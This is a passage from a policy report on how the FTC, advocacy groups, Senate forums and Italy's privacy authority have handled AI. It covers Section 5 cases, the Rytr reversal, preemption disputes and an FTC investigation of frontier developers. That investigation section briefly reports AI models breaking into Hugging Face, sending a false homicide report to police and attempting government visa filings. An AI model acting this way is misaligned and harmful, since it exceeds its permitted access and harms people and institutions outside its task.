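Section 5 of the FTC Act originally covered only "unfair methods of competition", so the agency had trouble protecting customers when no competitor had been harmed. Congress added "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in 1938. Because that wording names no product, the FTC needed no new law to apply it first to patent medicines, then to websites and chatbots, though banks, airlines and a few other businesses are outside its authority.

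To prove deception, the FTC must show that a company made a claim, left something out or followed a practice that was likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably. The claim, omission or practice must also be material, meaning that it is likely to affect what people buy or do. The agency does not have to prove that the company intended to mislead anyone or, as the advocacy group Free Press (2026) points out, that any particular consumer was fooled. This test depends little on the technology, as a case from April 2025 shows. Workado, a software company, advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98 percent accurate, but the FTC alleged that it was right only 53 percent of the time on general writing.

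A practice can be unfair even if the company makes no false claim. It must cause, or be likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that outweighs any benefits to consumers or competition. Congress wrote this test into the statute in 1994 to limit the agency's power, after the FTC had used a looser idea of unfairness in the 1970s to propose restrictions on television advertising to children.

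The FTC applied the test to AI most clearly in its December 2023 case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. The company had used facial recognition to look for shoplifters, and the FTC alleged that false matches led staff to follow, search and accuse innocent customers. Rite Aid had not lied to those shoppers about the software, but most did not know it was there, so they could not avoid it.

### What the agency can order

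Most cases end in a consent order, a settlement in which the company admits no fault but accepts restrictions, commonly for twenty years. The agency generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court also stopped it from going straight to federal court for refunds, although it can still win money through a slower procedure or by agreement. The agency can seek fines of more than $50,000 per violation once a company breaks an order or one of its specific rules.

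The FTC's harshest measure against AI companies is an order to delete models, which lawyers call algorithmic disgorgement. In 2021 it alleged that Everalbum, a photo storage app company, had misled users about facial recognition and had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts. The company had also used customers' photos to train its own recognition software. The settlement required it to delete the photos and any models built with them, on the reasoning that a company should not keep what it gained from misused data. Rite Aid had to make similar deletions and stop using facial recognition for surveillance for five years.

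The FTC has never ordered a developer to delete a frontier model. Deletion would cost a frontier developer far more than it would cost a photo app, because developers have no reliable way to remove one body of data from a finished model without retraining it. The threat of such an order may matter more than the order itself, because it gives a company a strong reason to settle.

All these remedies come after a violation, and the agency cannot require a safety test beforehand unless an earlier order already binds the company.

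### People whom nobody misled

If a model helped an attacker shut down a town's water supply, the deception test would not cover the residents, who never read the developer's advertising, or the attacker, who was not misled. Unfairness fits better, because the residents could not have avoided the harm. But the FTC would have to show that releasing the model was likely to cause such an injury, which is difficult before the first attack, and that the danger outweighed the model's benefits to millions of other people. It would also have to justify suing the developer for the attacker's actions. The statute's limit to "consumers" may be the easiest obstacle to overcome, because the agency has read that word broadly, to include small businesses and people who never bought anything from the defendant.

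The FTC can get around this problem when a developer has made promises. If a company tells its customers that it tests its models thoroughly and keeps them contained, and it does not, the FTC can act against it for deception, regardless of who was hurt. The agency's power therefore depends on what the company chose to say, so a developer that promised nothing about safety would be harder to reach than a more careful one that published its procedures and fell short of them.

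### Building the claim, 2023 to 2024

In April 2023 Lina Khan, President Biden's FTC chair, signed a joint statement on automated systems with the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC). "There is no AI exemption to the laws on the books," Khan said. Each agency listed laws it already enforced, and the statement created no new duties. The CFPB cited the rule that a lender must give a rejected applicant specific reasons, even if its algorithm is too complex for the lender to explain. The Justice Department cited a brief arguing that the Fair Housing Act covers tenant-screening software, the EEOC cited its guidance on disability discrimination, and the FTC cited its orders to delete algorithms.

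The EEOC followed in September 2023 with a $365,000 settlement from iTutorGroup, whose software had automatically rejected older job applicants. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (2026) describes that software as an AI tool. The law firm Seyfarth reports that the EEOC has never brought an AI case, so it evidently does not count the software as AI, perhaps because the program only had to compare a birth date with a cutoff. Much of the joint statement relied on disparate impact, and in April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to make enforcing that theory a low priority.

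The FTC's first inquiry into a frontier developer became public in July 2023, when the Washington Post published a 20-page demand for information that the agency had sent to OpenAI. An advocacy group had filed a complaint about GPT-4 that March. The FTC asked how OpenAI dealt with false statements that ChatGPT made about real people, and about a bug that had shown some users other people's chat titles and payment details. The bug was an ordinary data security issue, but the question about false statements extended to people who might never have been customers. The agency has not announced any result.

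Operation AI Comply, in September 2024, was closer to the FTC's traditional work. The agency announced actions against five companies. According to the law firm Reed Smith, FTC staff described three of them as old-fashioned schemes selling business opportunities. The sellers promised easy income from online shops that AI would supposedly run or improve.

The fourth company, DoNotPay, sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer" and said customers could use it to sue for assault without a human lawyer. The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether the program's work matched a human lawyer's and had employed no lawyers to check it. That satisfied each part of the deception test, because the company had made a claim about quality, a reasonable person could believe it, and people were unlikely to have paid for the service without it. The agency did not need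 to show that a customer had lost a case or examine how the software worked. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000, warn past subscribers and stop comparing its service to a professional without evidence. The commissioners approved the case unanimously, and the agency made the order final in February 2025, after Trump had chosen Andrew Ferguson as the new chairman.

### Rytr and the limits of blaming the toolmaker

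The fifth company, Rytr, sold a general writing assistant with a feature for testimonials and reviews. From a few words of input, the feature produced detailed reviews with particulars the user had not supplied. The FTC alleged that its "likely only use" was to help subscribers post fake reviews that would deceive other people, as Broadband Breakfast reports. Unlike the other four companies, Rytr was not accused of lying to its own customers. In the consent order, it agreed to stop selling any service for generating reviews.

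Ferguson, then a commissioner in the Republican minority, dissented with Melissa Holyoak. He argued that unfairness requires proof of a substantial and unavoidable injury, and that the agency was stretching its authority by punishing a developer for what others might do with a tool with many uses. His argument had some merit, because the complaint relied on the number of reviews subscribers had generated, not on evidence that they had fooled shoppers. But a shopper who reads a fake review cannot tell where it came from, so proof of injury will be hard to find in almost any case of this kind.

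The dissent became the agency's position fifteen months later. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told the FTC to review investigations begun under Biden and to reconsider any final orders that "unduly burden AI innovation". On 22 December 2025 the commission set the Rytr order aside, its first action under the plan, according to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog. It found that the original complaint had not described a violation. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025) reports the agency's statement that condemning a technology "simply because it potentially could be used in a problematic manner" was inconsistent with the law.

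A separate 2024 FTC rule still bans fake reviews and carries fines, so shoppers kept some protection. The bigger loss was the precedent, because the Rytr case was the closest the agency had come to holding the maker of a general-purpose AI tool responsible for its customers' misuse. That responsibility is also the main question about frontier models and cyberattacks. After the reversal, Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation* told companies to expect the FTC to require evidence of consumer harm before alleging unfairness. The agency continued to bring false advertising cases. Holland & Knight's *A Look At The FTC's Current Approach To AI Regulation* calls this a "dual approach", in which the agency pursues companies that misdescribe their AI but largely leaves the AI's capabilities alone.

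### Companion chatbots

Some of the products that worried Ferguson's commission fell outside that division. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies, to explain how they run companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner. It approved the orders 3–0 under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it demand information for a study without suspecting anyone of breaking the law. It asked how the companies enforce age limits and what they do with personal details from conversations. Commissioner Holyoak said she had encouraged the study after reports that chatbots had alarming exchanges with young users and that employees had warned their companies about the risk.

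Such studies often take years, as DLA Piper (2025) warned at the time. On 23 June 2026, nine months after the orders, Ferguson still described the report as forthcoming, according to MLex (2026), a regulatory news service. He expected it to help lawmakers and guide the agency's enforcement, which he suggested would be cautious at first.

On 14 October 2026, without waiting for the study, eight states sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misled users, including children, about the safety of ChatGPT. They sued under their own consumer protection laws, many of which resemble Section 5.

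### The December 2025 order

In the same month that the FTC dropped the Rytr case, Trump asked it to limit what the states could do. Congress had already declined to help. In July 2025 the Senate had voted 99 to 1 against a proposal to block state AI laws, which state attorneys general of both parties had opposed. Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December, therefore worked through agencies that the president could direct:

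- The Justice Department was to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department was to identify state laws that it considered too burdensome and make some federal broadband money depend on them.
- The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national disclosure standard that would override conflicting state rules.
- The FTC was to explain when Section 5 preempts state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models.

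The order gave the FTC 90 days, but the agency took more than six months. On 1 July 2026, after a 2–0 vote, it released its *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) for public comment. A policy statement explains how an agency intends to use its powers but, unlike a rule, does not bind companies.

According to the FTC, AI companies have said or implied for years that their systems try to give the best and most accurate answer possible, and consumers reasonably believe them. In its view, a developer that secretly steers answers towards some other goal, such as an ideological one, is therefore deceiving its customers, even if a state law requires the steering. The agency concluded that such a state law conflicts with Section 5 of the FTC Act. The Act contains no express preemption provision, so the FTC argued that it preempts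 the state law by implication. The agency's main example was Colorado's AI law, because it feared that a developer liable for discriminatory results would change its model's answers to avoid them.

The agency did not treat ordinary mistakes as deception, so a chatbot that invents a fact because of its technical limits does not violate Section 5 on that ground alone. A company can also avoid liability by telling users plainly and repeatedly what goals its model has, but a sentence buried in the terms of service would not be enough.

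That last point undermines the claim about preemption. If disclosure cures the deception, a company can comply with both Colorado's law and Section 5 by telling its users that it follows the state law, so Colorado does not force it to deceive anyone. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) raises a version of this objection and sets out the FTC's best reply. Courts sometimes strike down a state law that obstructs the purpose of a federal one, even when a company could obey both, and the agency could argue that pressure from Colorado makes secret steering more likely. The reply seems weak because it would let Section 5 displace a state law based on a prediction about how companies will behave.

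### The attorneys general answer

Twenty-one attorneys general, from twenty states and the District of Columbia, asked the FTC on 31 July not to adopt the statement. Massachusetts led the group, which also included California, New York and Colorado. They agreed with the agency that AI companies should be held responsible for misleading claims, but rejected its idea that a model has a neutral output that state law could distort, because developers choose the training data and then adjust the model's behaviour, often several times. In their letter, they gave the example of models that companies train to refuse to help with weapons of mass destruction, which they consider no less accurate as a result. By the same reasoning, a hiring tool corrected for unlawful bias does what an employer would expect of a lawful product.

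Their legal argument was that only Congress can preempt state law by statute, that courts decide what a statute displaces, and that an agency has no power of its own to declare a state law void. They contrasted the FTC Act with the federal law on cigarette labels, in which Congress expressly barred certain state requirements. Section 5 of the FTC Act contains no such provision, and states have enforced similar laws alongside it from the start.

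Groups that rarely agree on technology policy made the same objection. TechFreedom (2026), a think tank generally wary of regulation, had told the agency in March that Section 5 "by its terms, preempts no state law". The International Center for Law & Economics, another frequent critic of regulation, wrote that implied preemption fits poorly with the FTC Act. It suggested the agency might only mean that following a state law is no defence to a deception charge, which is a much narrower claim. EFF (2026), a digital rights group, argued with Public Knowledge and Fight for the Future that the statement would also violate the First Amendment, because the government would be judging which answers were accurate enough. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026) and eight other organisations asked the FTC to withdraw the draft.

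No court had tested the theory when Arnold & Porter reviewed it on 24 July. Commentary from later in the year, such as DiResta's *The Federal Trade Commission's Current Approach to AI Regulation*, still treated the statement as a proposal. A judge may have little to decide until the FTC makes it final or a company cites it against a state. It could still affect companies in the meantime. A company that sells a hiring tool in Colorado has to consider that it might face questions from the FTC if it corrects for bias and a lawsuit from the state if it doesn't.

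### Trump v. Slaughter

Two days before the FTC released the draft, the Supreme Court ruled on who controls the agency. Congress had set up the FTC as an independent commission of five members with staggered seven-year terms and no more than three members from one party. A president could remove a member only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". According to the ABA Journal, Trump fired both Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, in March 2025 without giving any such reason. Slaughter sued and won in the lower courts, which relied on *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, a 1935 decision that had upheld the same protection after President Franklin Roosevelt fired an FTC commissioner.

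On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled against her by 6 votes to 3 and overruled the 1935 decision, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the limit on removing FTC members violates the Constitution. He accepted that some offices hold no executive power, and gave the federal courts and the Federal Reserve as examples. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) notes that he did not mention agencies such as the EEOC, which leaves their protections in doubt. Trump has also fired Democratic members of the EEOC and the Consumer Product Safety Commission.

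The rules on terms and party balance remain, but they have less effect than they appear to because no law requires a president to fill the minority party's seats. The commission had only two members, both Republicans, according to Boursorama's *La FTC s'intéresse à l'IA de Google dans les établissements scolaires*, a Reuters report. Trump had nominated a third, Chris Mufarrige, who runs the agency's consumer protection work.

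The empty seats may matter as much for AI policy as the president's power to dismiss commissioners. Ferguson wrote his Rytr dissent as a minority commissioner, and it gave the agency an argument to use when the majority changed. The draft on AI accuracy passed without a dissent, so the strongest objections came from outside, in comments that the commission may ignore. The Consumer Federation of America (2026) told the FTC that the draft damaged its credibility as an independent agency by tying it to a political agenda. The Court had just held that the Constitution does not allow Congress to guarantee that independence. The ruling probably did not cause the draft. An order from the previous December required it, and the agency was already following the president's AI policy before the ruling. But if Congress modeled a new frontier AI commission on the FTC, the president could apparently control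 it in the same way.

### An investigation of frontier developers

By autumn 2026 Ferguson was applying Section 5 more broadly. At a Reuters event on 25 September he said that companies must answer for what their AI agents do, and compared an agent to a tool following someone's instructions. Five days later the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for developers. Capelouto and Gold (2026), in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*, reported that the inquiry had begun before the OpenAI model's break-in at Hugging Face.

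The agency sent the two developers demands for documents on 14 October, each more than 50 pages long. On 26 October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). Anthropic warned investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models. As of early November the FTC had announced no charges.

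The incidents involved people and institutions, including Hugging Face, that were not customers of either company. Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had sent a false report of a homicide to the Philadelphia police in July. Its agents had also tried to fill in visa forms on the State Department's website. The documents the FTC requested suggest how it may try to fit such conduct into its mandate. Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, lists marketing materials and privacy policies alongside records of the incidents and safeguards. The agency could use these to compare the companies' public statements about safety with their conduct, which would make this a deception case. Zweifel-Keegan, in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, points out that the agency could do the same if a company broke the voluntary commitments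 that leading developers made at the White House in September.

Ferguson can fairly reconcile this with his position on Rytr. Rytr's customers would have written the fake reviews, whereas OpenAI itself controlled the models that broke into Hugging Face, and the break-in had an actual victim. But this distinction would not cover a developer whose released model helps a stranger commit a crime, so the gap over misuse left by the Rytr reversal remains.

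The FTC has also sought to apply its mandate to personalised pricing. In a draft statement, it proposed to treat undisclosed prices based on a shopper's own data as potentially deceptive or unfair, but conceded that it cannot ban the practice outright, according to the Global Advertising Lawyers Alliance's *FTC Targets Undisclosed Personalized Pricing Practices* (2026).

The broad wording of the FTC's statute let the agency act against AI companies while Congress was still arguing over committees, but it also makes the agency's next steps hard for those companies to predict. In December 2025 the commission cancelled an order against a small AI company because it thought earlier commissioners had gone too far. Ten months later it was demanding records of how two of the largest AI companies tested their models. No statute changed in between, and a future chair, whom the president could dismiss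 at will, could close the new investigation without a change in statute.

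## Privacy and civil liberties groups, from the GPT-4 complaint to the Senate's closed forums

The FTC's first inquiry into OpenAI became public less than four months after a nonprofit asked for one. Civil society groups cannot give companies orders, so their influence depends on reaching someone who can. On AI, they have complained to agencies, gone to court and sought access to legislators, and their results have depended largely on whether the law required anyone to respond.

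### The GPT-4 complaint

The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a research and advocacy group in Washington, filed a 46-page complaint, *In the Matter of OpenAI*, with the FTC on 30 March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. The group alleged that GPT-4 was biased, deceptive and a danger to privacy and public safety, and that OpenAI had released it without an independent assessment.

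Much of the evidence in CAIDP's complaint came from OpenAI's own system card, a report on GPT-4's risks. In it, the company acknowledged that the model could reproduce demeaning stereotypes, draft phishing emails and make up facts convincingly. CAIDP quoted these passages to argue that OpenAI had sold the model knowing its faults. It also cited the bug that had exposed users' chat histories, and objected that the system card described no safety checks for children.

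CAIDP relied on both tests in Section 5 of the FTC Act, deception and unfairness. It argued that invented answers deceive readers, but OpenAI had publicly warned that ChatGPT sometimes gives wrong answers, which made it hard to accuse the company of hiding the fault. Unfairness suited the complaint better, because a warning does not always let people avoid an injury. But the FTC would still have needed to show substantial injury, and most of the filing quoted researchers, journalists and the police agency Europol on harms that might follow.

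To support its unfairness claim, CAIDP cited a clause that lets the FTC consider "established public policies". It named the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, which the US government has endorsed, and the Universal Guidelines for AI, a 2018 text that more than 300 experts and 70 organisations support. The OECD principles plausibly count as public policy, but the guidelines lack government backing, and accepting them would let advocates write the standard they ask an agency to enforce. In any case, the statute forbids the FTC to make public policy its main ground for finding a practice unfair, a limit that CAIDP quoted in a footnote.

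CAIDP asked the FTC to halt further commercial releases of GPT and to require independent assessments before any new release and throughout the product's life. It also wanted a public system for reporting incidents and rules setting minimum standards for generative AI. These tasks are close to those of a dedicated frontier AI institution, which the FTC is not. CAIDP accepted that existential risk, the possibility that AI could destroy humanity, lay outside the FTC's jurisdiction. But it quoted an open letter, published that month and signed by its president, Marc Rotenberg, that asked laboratories to pause training for six months and called for new authorities dedicated to AI.

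The FTC did not halt any release. Its July 2023 demand to OpenAI covered two problems CAIDP had raised, false statements and the chat-history bug, but the press had also reported both. The agency does not have to say what prompted an inquiry, and CAIDP cannot force it to reach a result.

### Complaints that an authority must handle

According to Meyer (2023), in *OpenAI's ChatGPT faces U.S. FTC complaint*, CAIDP's filing was part of a coordinated effort in which other groups called on European authorities to act. Complainants have a stronger position in Europe because the GDPR requires a data protection authority to investigate a complaint as far as appropriate and report on its progress within three months. If it doesn't, the complainant can go to court.

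Noyb, a Vienna group whose name is short for "none of your business", has used this right most against OpenAI. Its founder, Max Schrems, brought the cases in which the EU's highest court struck down two agreements on sending personal data to the United States. In April 2024 noyb announced a complaint in Austria because ChatGPT kept giving a wrong birth date for Schrems. The Star's *ChatGPT faces Austria complaint for ‘uncorrectable errors’* (2024), a Reuters story, reports noyb's claim that OpenAI refused to correct or erase the date, saying this was impossible. A wrong birth date does little harm, but the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate, so noyb did not have to prove an injury, whereas the FTC's unfairness test would have required it to.

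The second case was far more serious. When Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, used ChatGPT, it produced the false claim that a court had convicted him of murdering his own children. In March 2025 noyb (2025) complained to Norway's data protection authority as his representative under Article 80(1) of the GDPR, which Norway applies although it is outside the EU. Lomas (2025), in *ChatGPT hit with privacy complaint over defamatory hallucinations*, thought the complaint might be hard for regulators to ignore.

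Privacy authorities have a duty to handle complaints, but they can be slow to resolve them. After OpenAI named its Irish subsidiary as the provider of ChatGPT in Europe, the Austrian authority passed the birthday complaint to Ireland, where it was still open eleven months after noyb announced it, according to All Global News' *ChatGPT Privacy Complaint*. In Norway, noyb filed its complaint against the American company instead, apparently to keep the case from being sent to Dublin too.

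In *AI hallucinations*, noyb argues that false data may remain inside a model even after the chatbot stops repeating it, and that nobody can be sure it is gone unless the developer retrains the whole model. If an authority agreed, the consequences could go beyond one man's record, because a privacy statute's accuracy rule would then govern how a company builds a frontier model, though the authority would have no mandate to ask whether the same model can help with a cyberattack.

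### ACLU v. Clearview AI

Clearview AI copied billions of photos from websites, turned the faces in them into numerical templates called faceprints, and let its customers search for matches. It did this without the consent of the people in the photos, and no federal privacy law required it to ask. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 (BIPA) does require private companies to obtain consent before they collect faceprints or fingerprints, and it lets the people affected sue. They can claim $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. In 2019 the state's supreme court ruled that they need not show any harm beyond the violation itself.

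This private right to sue let the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) enforce BIPA by bringing a case itself, whereas CAIDP could only ask the FTC to act. The ACLU's Illinois branch had led the effort to pass the law, according to Engadget's *Clearview AI agrees to limit sales of facial recognition data*. In May 2020 the ACLU, that branch and four other organisations sued and sought court orders against Clearview. The plaintiffs included groups that work with survivors of sexual violence and with sex workers, who have particular reasons to fear a stranger with a face-search tool.

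Clearview answered that the First Amendment protected its activity and that Illinois could not regulate conduct elsewhere, according to DAIL's *ACLU v Clearview AI, Inc*, an entry in a database of AI litigation. The judge refused to dismiss the case in August 2021, and the parties settled the following May. The Circuit Court of Cook County's *Consent Order of Permanent and Time-Limited Injunctions Against Defendant Clearview AI, Inc* (2022) contains these terms:

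- Clearview may not give private companies or individuals access to its faceprint database anywhere in the United States, apart from exceptions that follow BIPA. This ban is permanent unless the law changes.
- For five years from 11 May 2022, it may not give access to Illinois state or local agencies, including the police, or to any private entity in the state.
- It may not give access to government employees who are acting on their own account.
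- Federal agencies, and agencies of other states, may remain customers.

Clearview admitted no liability, and the judge made no final ruling on either side's arguments, so the case binds no other company. Only the parties can enforce the order, so it falls to the ACLU and its partners to make sure Clearview complies.

The settlement restricted the Illinois police even though BIPA exempts government agencies. The ACLU achieved this by suing the supplier. A lawsuit against the state could not have done so, as a legal adviser to the state's police chiefs pointed out in ASIS International's *Settlement Would Restrict Database Sales, But Not Impact Clearview AI’s Overall Business*. This method works only where a legislature has given people the right to sue. An ACLU witness told Canadian legislators that BIPA was the only reason the group could bring the case, according to openparliament.ca. California's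 frontier AI statute, SB 53, lets only the attorney general seek penalties, so a group that suspects a frontier developer of breaking it can only ask the attorney general to act.

### The AI Insight Forums

In June 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, announced private meetings at which experts would brief senators on AI. He ran them with Martin Heinrich, a Democrat, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds and Todd Young. The table draws on attendance lists and reporting collected in Miller's *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker* (2023).

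| Date (2023) | Subject | Guests | Who was there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 September | Opening session | 22 | About 60 percent from large technology companies, including Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg |
| 24 October | Innovation | 21 | Venture capitalists and AI companies; the NAACP and the Center for Democracy and Technology |
| 1 November | Workforce | 15 | Five unions, four companies |
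| 1 November | High-impact uses | 16 | Seven from industry, including Clearview's chief executive; two from civil society |
| 8 November | Elections | 18 | Voting-rights groups, think tanks, technology companies, two state officials |
| 8 November | Privacy and liability | 16 | Public Knowledge, Color of Change, Mozilla, trade associations |
| 29 November | Transparency and copyright | 19 | Media and music companies, three unions |
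| 6 December | Long-term risks | 17 | OpenAI, Anthropic, academics, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute |
| 6 December | National security | 21 | Mostly technology and defence; the ACLU, the Brennan Center and one union |

The guest lists were more balanced than the forums' reputation suggests. Of the 108 guests at the first six forums, 44 came from industry and nearly 40 from civil society, though the civil society count includes unions and think tanks such as the Heritage Foundation. The imbalance was worst at the opening session, which more than 65 senators attended, and at the one on national security. Only two senators besides the hosts were listed for the later session on long-term risks. None of the guest lists includes CAIDP or two of the best-known digital rights groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF). Clearview's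 chief executive attended, eighteen months after the company settled with the ACLU, and people in the room told Miller that the executive got a notable amount of time to speak.

Schumer wanted experts to talk to one another and look for consensus "while senators and our staffs and others just listen", as VentureBeat quoted him. The argument for closing the forums was that people speak more frankly without cameras, and some participants agreed. Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, said she had expected a "nothingburger" and had learned a lot. The format also avoided the question of which committee had jurisdiction over AI. But senators could not question the guests, and Axios (2024) reported that some resented it. The chance to cross-examine a chief executive is much of what makes a hearing useful.

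On 15 May 2024, the forums' hosts published their conclusions in the Senate AI Working Group's *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The report encouraged Congress to reach, as soon as possible, funding of "at least $32 billion per year for (non-defense) AI innovation". Roll Call (2024) noted that the figure came from a 2021 commission led by Eric Schmidt, a former Google chief executive. Schmidt had been a guest at two of the forums. The report supported a federal privacy law and money for CAISI. It left regulation to the committees and asked them to work out when developers should have to let someone evaluate a model before release.

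EPIC's *Senate AI Roadmap Fails to Recognize or Address AI Harms* (2024) described the Senate's plan as a roadmap for developing AI rather than regulating it. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, who run the AI Now Institute, called the forums a "stalling tactic" (Kak and Myers West). In a rival report, a coalition that included EPIC and CAIDP accused the Senate of pledging $32 billion of public money (Friends of the Earth). The four senators behind the roadmap had no power to pledge anything, but the critics were right that it proposed no binding duty on AI companies. Even Public Knowledge, which took part in one session, complained that the forums amplified large companies.

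Rotenberg and Merve Hickok, who both signed the GPT-4 complaint, wrote to Schumer in June 2023 asking for open meetings. They raised the issue again in November 2026, during the debate over who should lead the new Senate majority. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) argue in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* that secrecy contributed to the failure of several bipartisan bills, because neither the press nor the public understood the proposals or the need to act. They want the new Senate to hold public hearings and set a timetable for legislation.

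The groups' complaint about access is stronger than their claim about results. Guests' written statements became public, but there is no full record of what companies told senators. Yet Senate committees held open hearings on AI in the same week as the first forum, and most of the bills discussed at those hearings have not become law either. Disagreements over preemption have since stopped bills whose text was public.

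### Preemption, licensing and a frontier institution

Privacy and civil liberties groups have taken mixed positions on frontier AI legislation, though their record might suggest they would welcome a public body for frontier AI. They have been most consistent in opposing preemption of state laws. The ACLU and EPIC campaigned against the moratorium on state AI laws that the Senate rejected in July 2025, and the ACLU opposed the preemption in the Great American AI Act a year later.

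The Clearview case helps explain the opposition to preemption. It was one of the ACLU's biggest wins against an AI company, and it relied on BIPA, a state law with no federal equivalent. The June 2026 draft would have left BIPA alone because it exempted general privacy laws, but it would have stopped states from writing a similar law for model developers that included a right to sue. Opposing the preemption also meant opposing the draft's audit and disclosure duties, which were in the same package. Representative Lori Trahan's later outline would preempt only weaker state laws, which removes much of the objection.

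A second worry is that a body built around national security would neglect civil rights. At the ninth forum, the ACLU and the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, objected that federal AI safeguards already exempted intelligence and defence agencies, which the ACLU called a "two-tiered approach". An institution that tests whether models could help with weapons would work closely with those agencies and keep many of its findings secret. The British case gives the worry some support. When the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in 2025, it said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

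Civil liberties lawyers have a different objection to licensing, because they distrust any rule that requires the state's permission to publish. In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed that developers of models such as GPT-4 should need a licence from an independent body. A similar dispute arose in the 1990s, when the government required Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, to get an arms-export licence before publishing an encryption program. EFF helped him sue, and in 1999 a federal appeals panel held that the licensing scheme violated the First Amendment. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing, so the question was never settled.

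The analogy is closest for open models, whose developers publish the trained parameters. EFF employees signed a 2023 statement, organised by Mozilla, which rejected the idea that only tight proprietary control could make AI safe. Mark Surman, Mozilla's president, suspected that some of the companies warning about open models were protecting themselves from competition. But other programmers read Bernstein's program to understand an idea, while nobody reads the billions of numbers in a model's parameters, so a court could well treat running them as conduct rather than speech.

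Companies can also use the free-speech argument against the groups that make it. Clearview used it against BIPA, and the ACLU replied that the law did not directly regulate speech and would be constitutional even if a court reviewed it as a speech regulation. In a brief supporting the ACLU, EFF accepted that making faceprints deserves some First Amendment protection but argued that requiring consent was justified. On that reasoning, a duty to test a model and report the results would be much easier to defend than a ban on releasing one without a licence.

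The two agendas also overlap on testing and reporting. In its complaint, CAIDP asked for independent assessment before and after release to address bias, children's safety and cyberattacks alike. At the forum on elections, Damon Hewitt of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law also asked for tests at both stages, out of concern about voter suppression. A requirement to document training, admit outside auditors and report incidents applies whether the auditors are checking if a model is racially biased or if it can help someone work with a pathogen.

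Bias audits and security tests overlap only in part. Testing a hiring tool for bias requires data about actual applicants, while testing a model for weapons knowledge requires specialists and often secrecy. A civil rights lawyer also needs results that can be used in court, and a security agency may refuse to release them. One audit law could serve both purposes only if it said who sees the findings.

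Some groups want a new regulator, though not necessarily one for frontier models. At the privacy forum, Chris Lewis of Public Knowledge argued for an expert agency over digital platforms that could keep up with innovation. He thought existing law could handle some AI disputes, such as those over copyright and civil rights. The danger that CAIDP conceded was outside the FTC's authority would still need a body with the mandate to deal with it.

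## Italy's privacy authority and ChatGPT

On 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali (the Garante, or Garante Privacy), ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. No complaint had prompted the order. On the same day, the Center for AI and Digital Policy asked the FTC to halt new releases of GPT. ChatGPT went offline in Italy and returned four weeks later with several changes.

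### An emergency order

The ChatGPT bug that exposed users' data on 20 March affected 440 people in Italy. The Garante learned of it from the press and opened an inquiry that soon went beyond the bug. It gave four grounds for its order: OpenAI had no evident legal basis for training its models on personal data; ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about real people; OpenAI had not properly informed its users or the people whose data it had collected from the web; and nothing stopped young children from signing up, although OpenAI's terms set a minimum age of 13.

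The Garante normally decides as a panel of four. In urgent cases its president may act alone, but the measure lapses unless the panel ratifies it within 30 days. President Pasquale Stanzione signed the order, and the panel ratified it on 8 April. The order relied on the GDPR, which lets a data protection authority limit or ban processing, even temporarily. The Garante did not have to complete its investigation first. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, OpenAI had 20 days to respond. OpenAI itself blocked access from Italy, since a chatbot cannot answer without processing what people type.

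Matteo Salvini, a deputy prime minister, called the order disproportionate. The government had no power to lift it.

### How a privacy law reaches a language model

The GDPR applies to any information about an identifiable person, including public information, and to almost anything a company does with it. OpenAI told the Garante that it trained its models on public internet text, licensed material, and text from users and its own trainers. Text from the web contains the names, careers and opinions of millions of people, many of whom have never used a chatbot. To use this data, a company needs one of six legal bases, such as consent or a "legitimate interest" that outweighs the interests of the people concerned. It must also normally tell those people that it is using their data.

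False answers about people raise a second legal issue, under the GDPR's accuracy rule. Italian courts also recognise a right to personal identity, which protects people from being misrepresented. *ChatGPT, dati e identità personale*, an academic article on the order, treats a model's errors about real people as interference with that identity.

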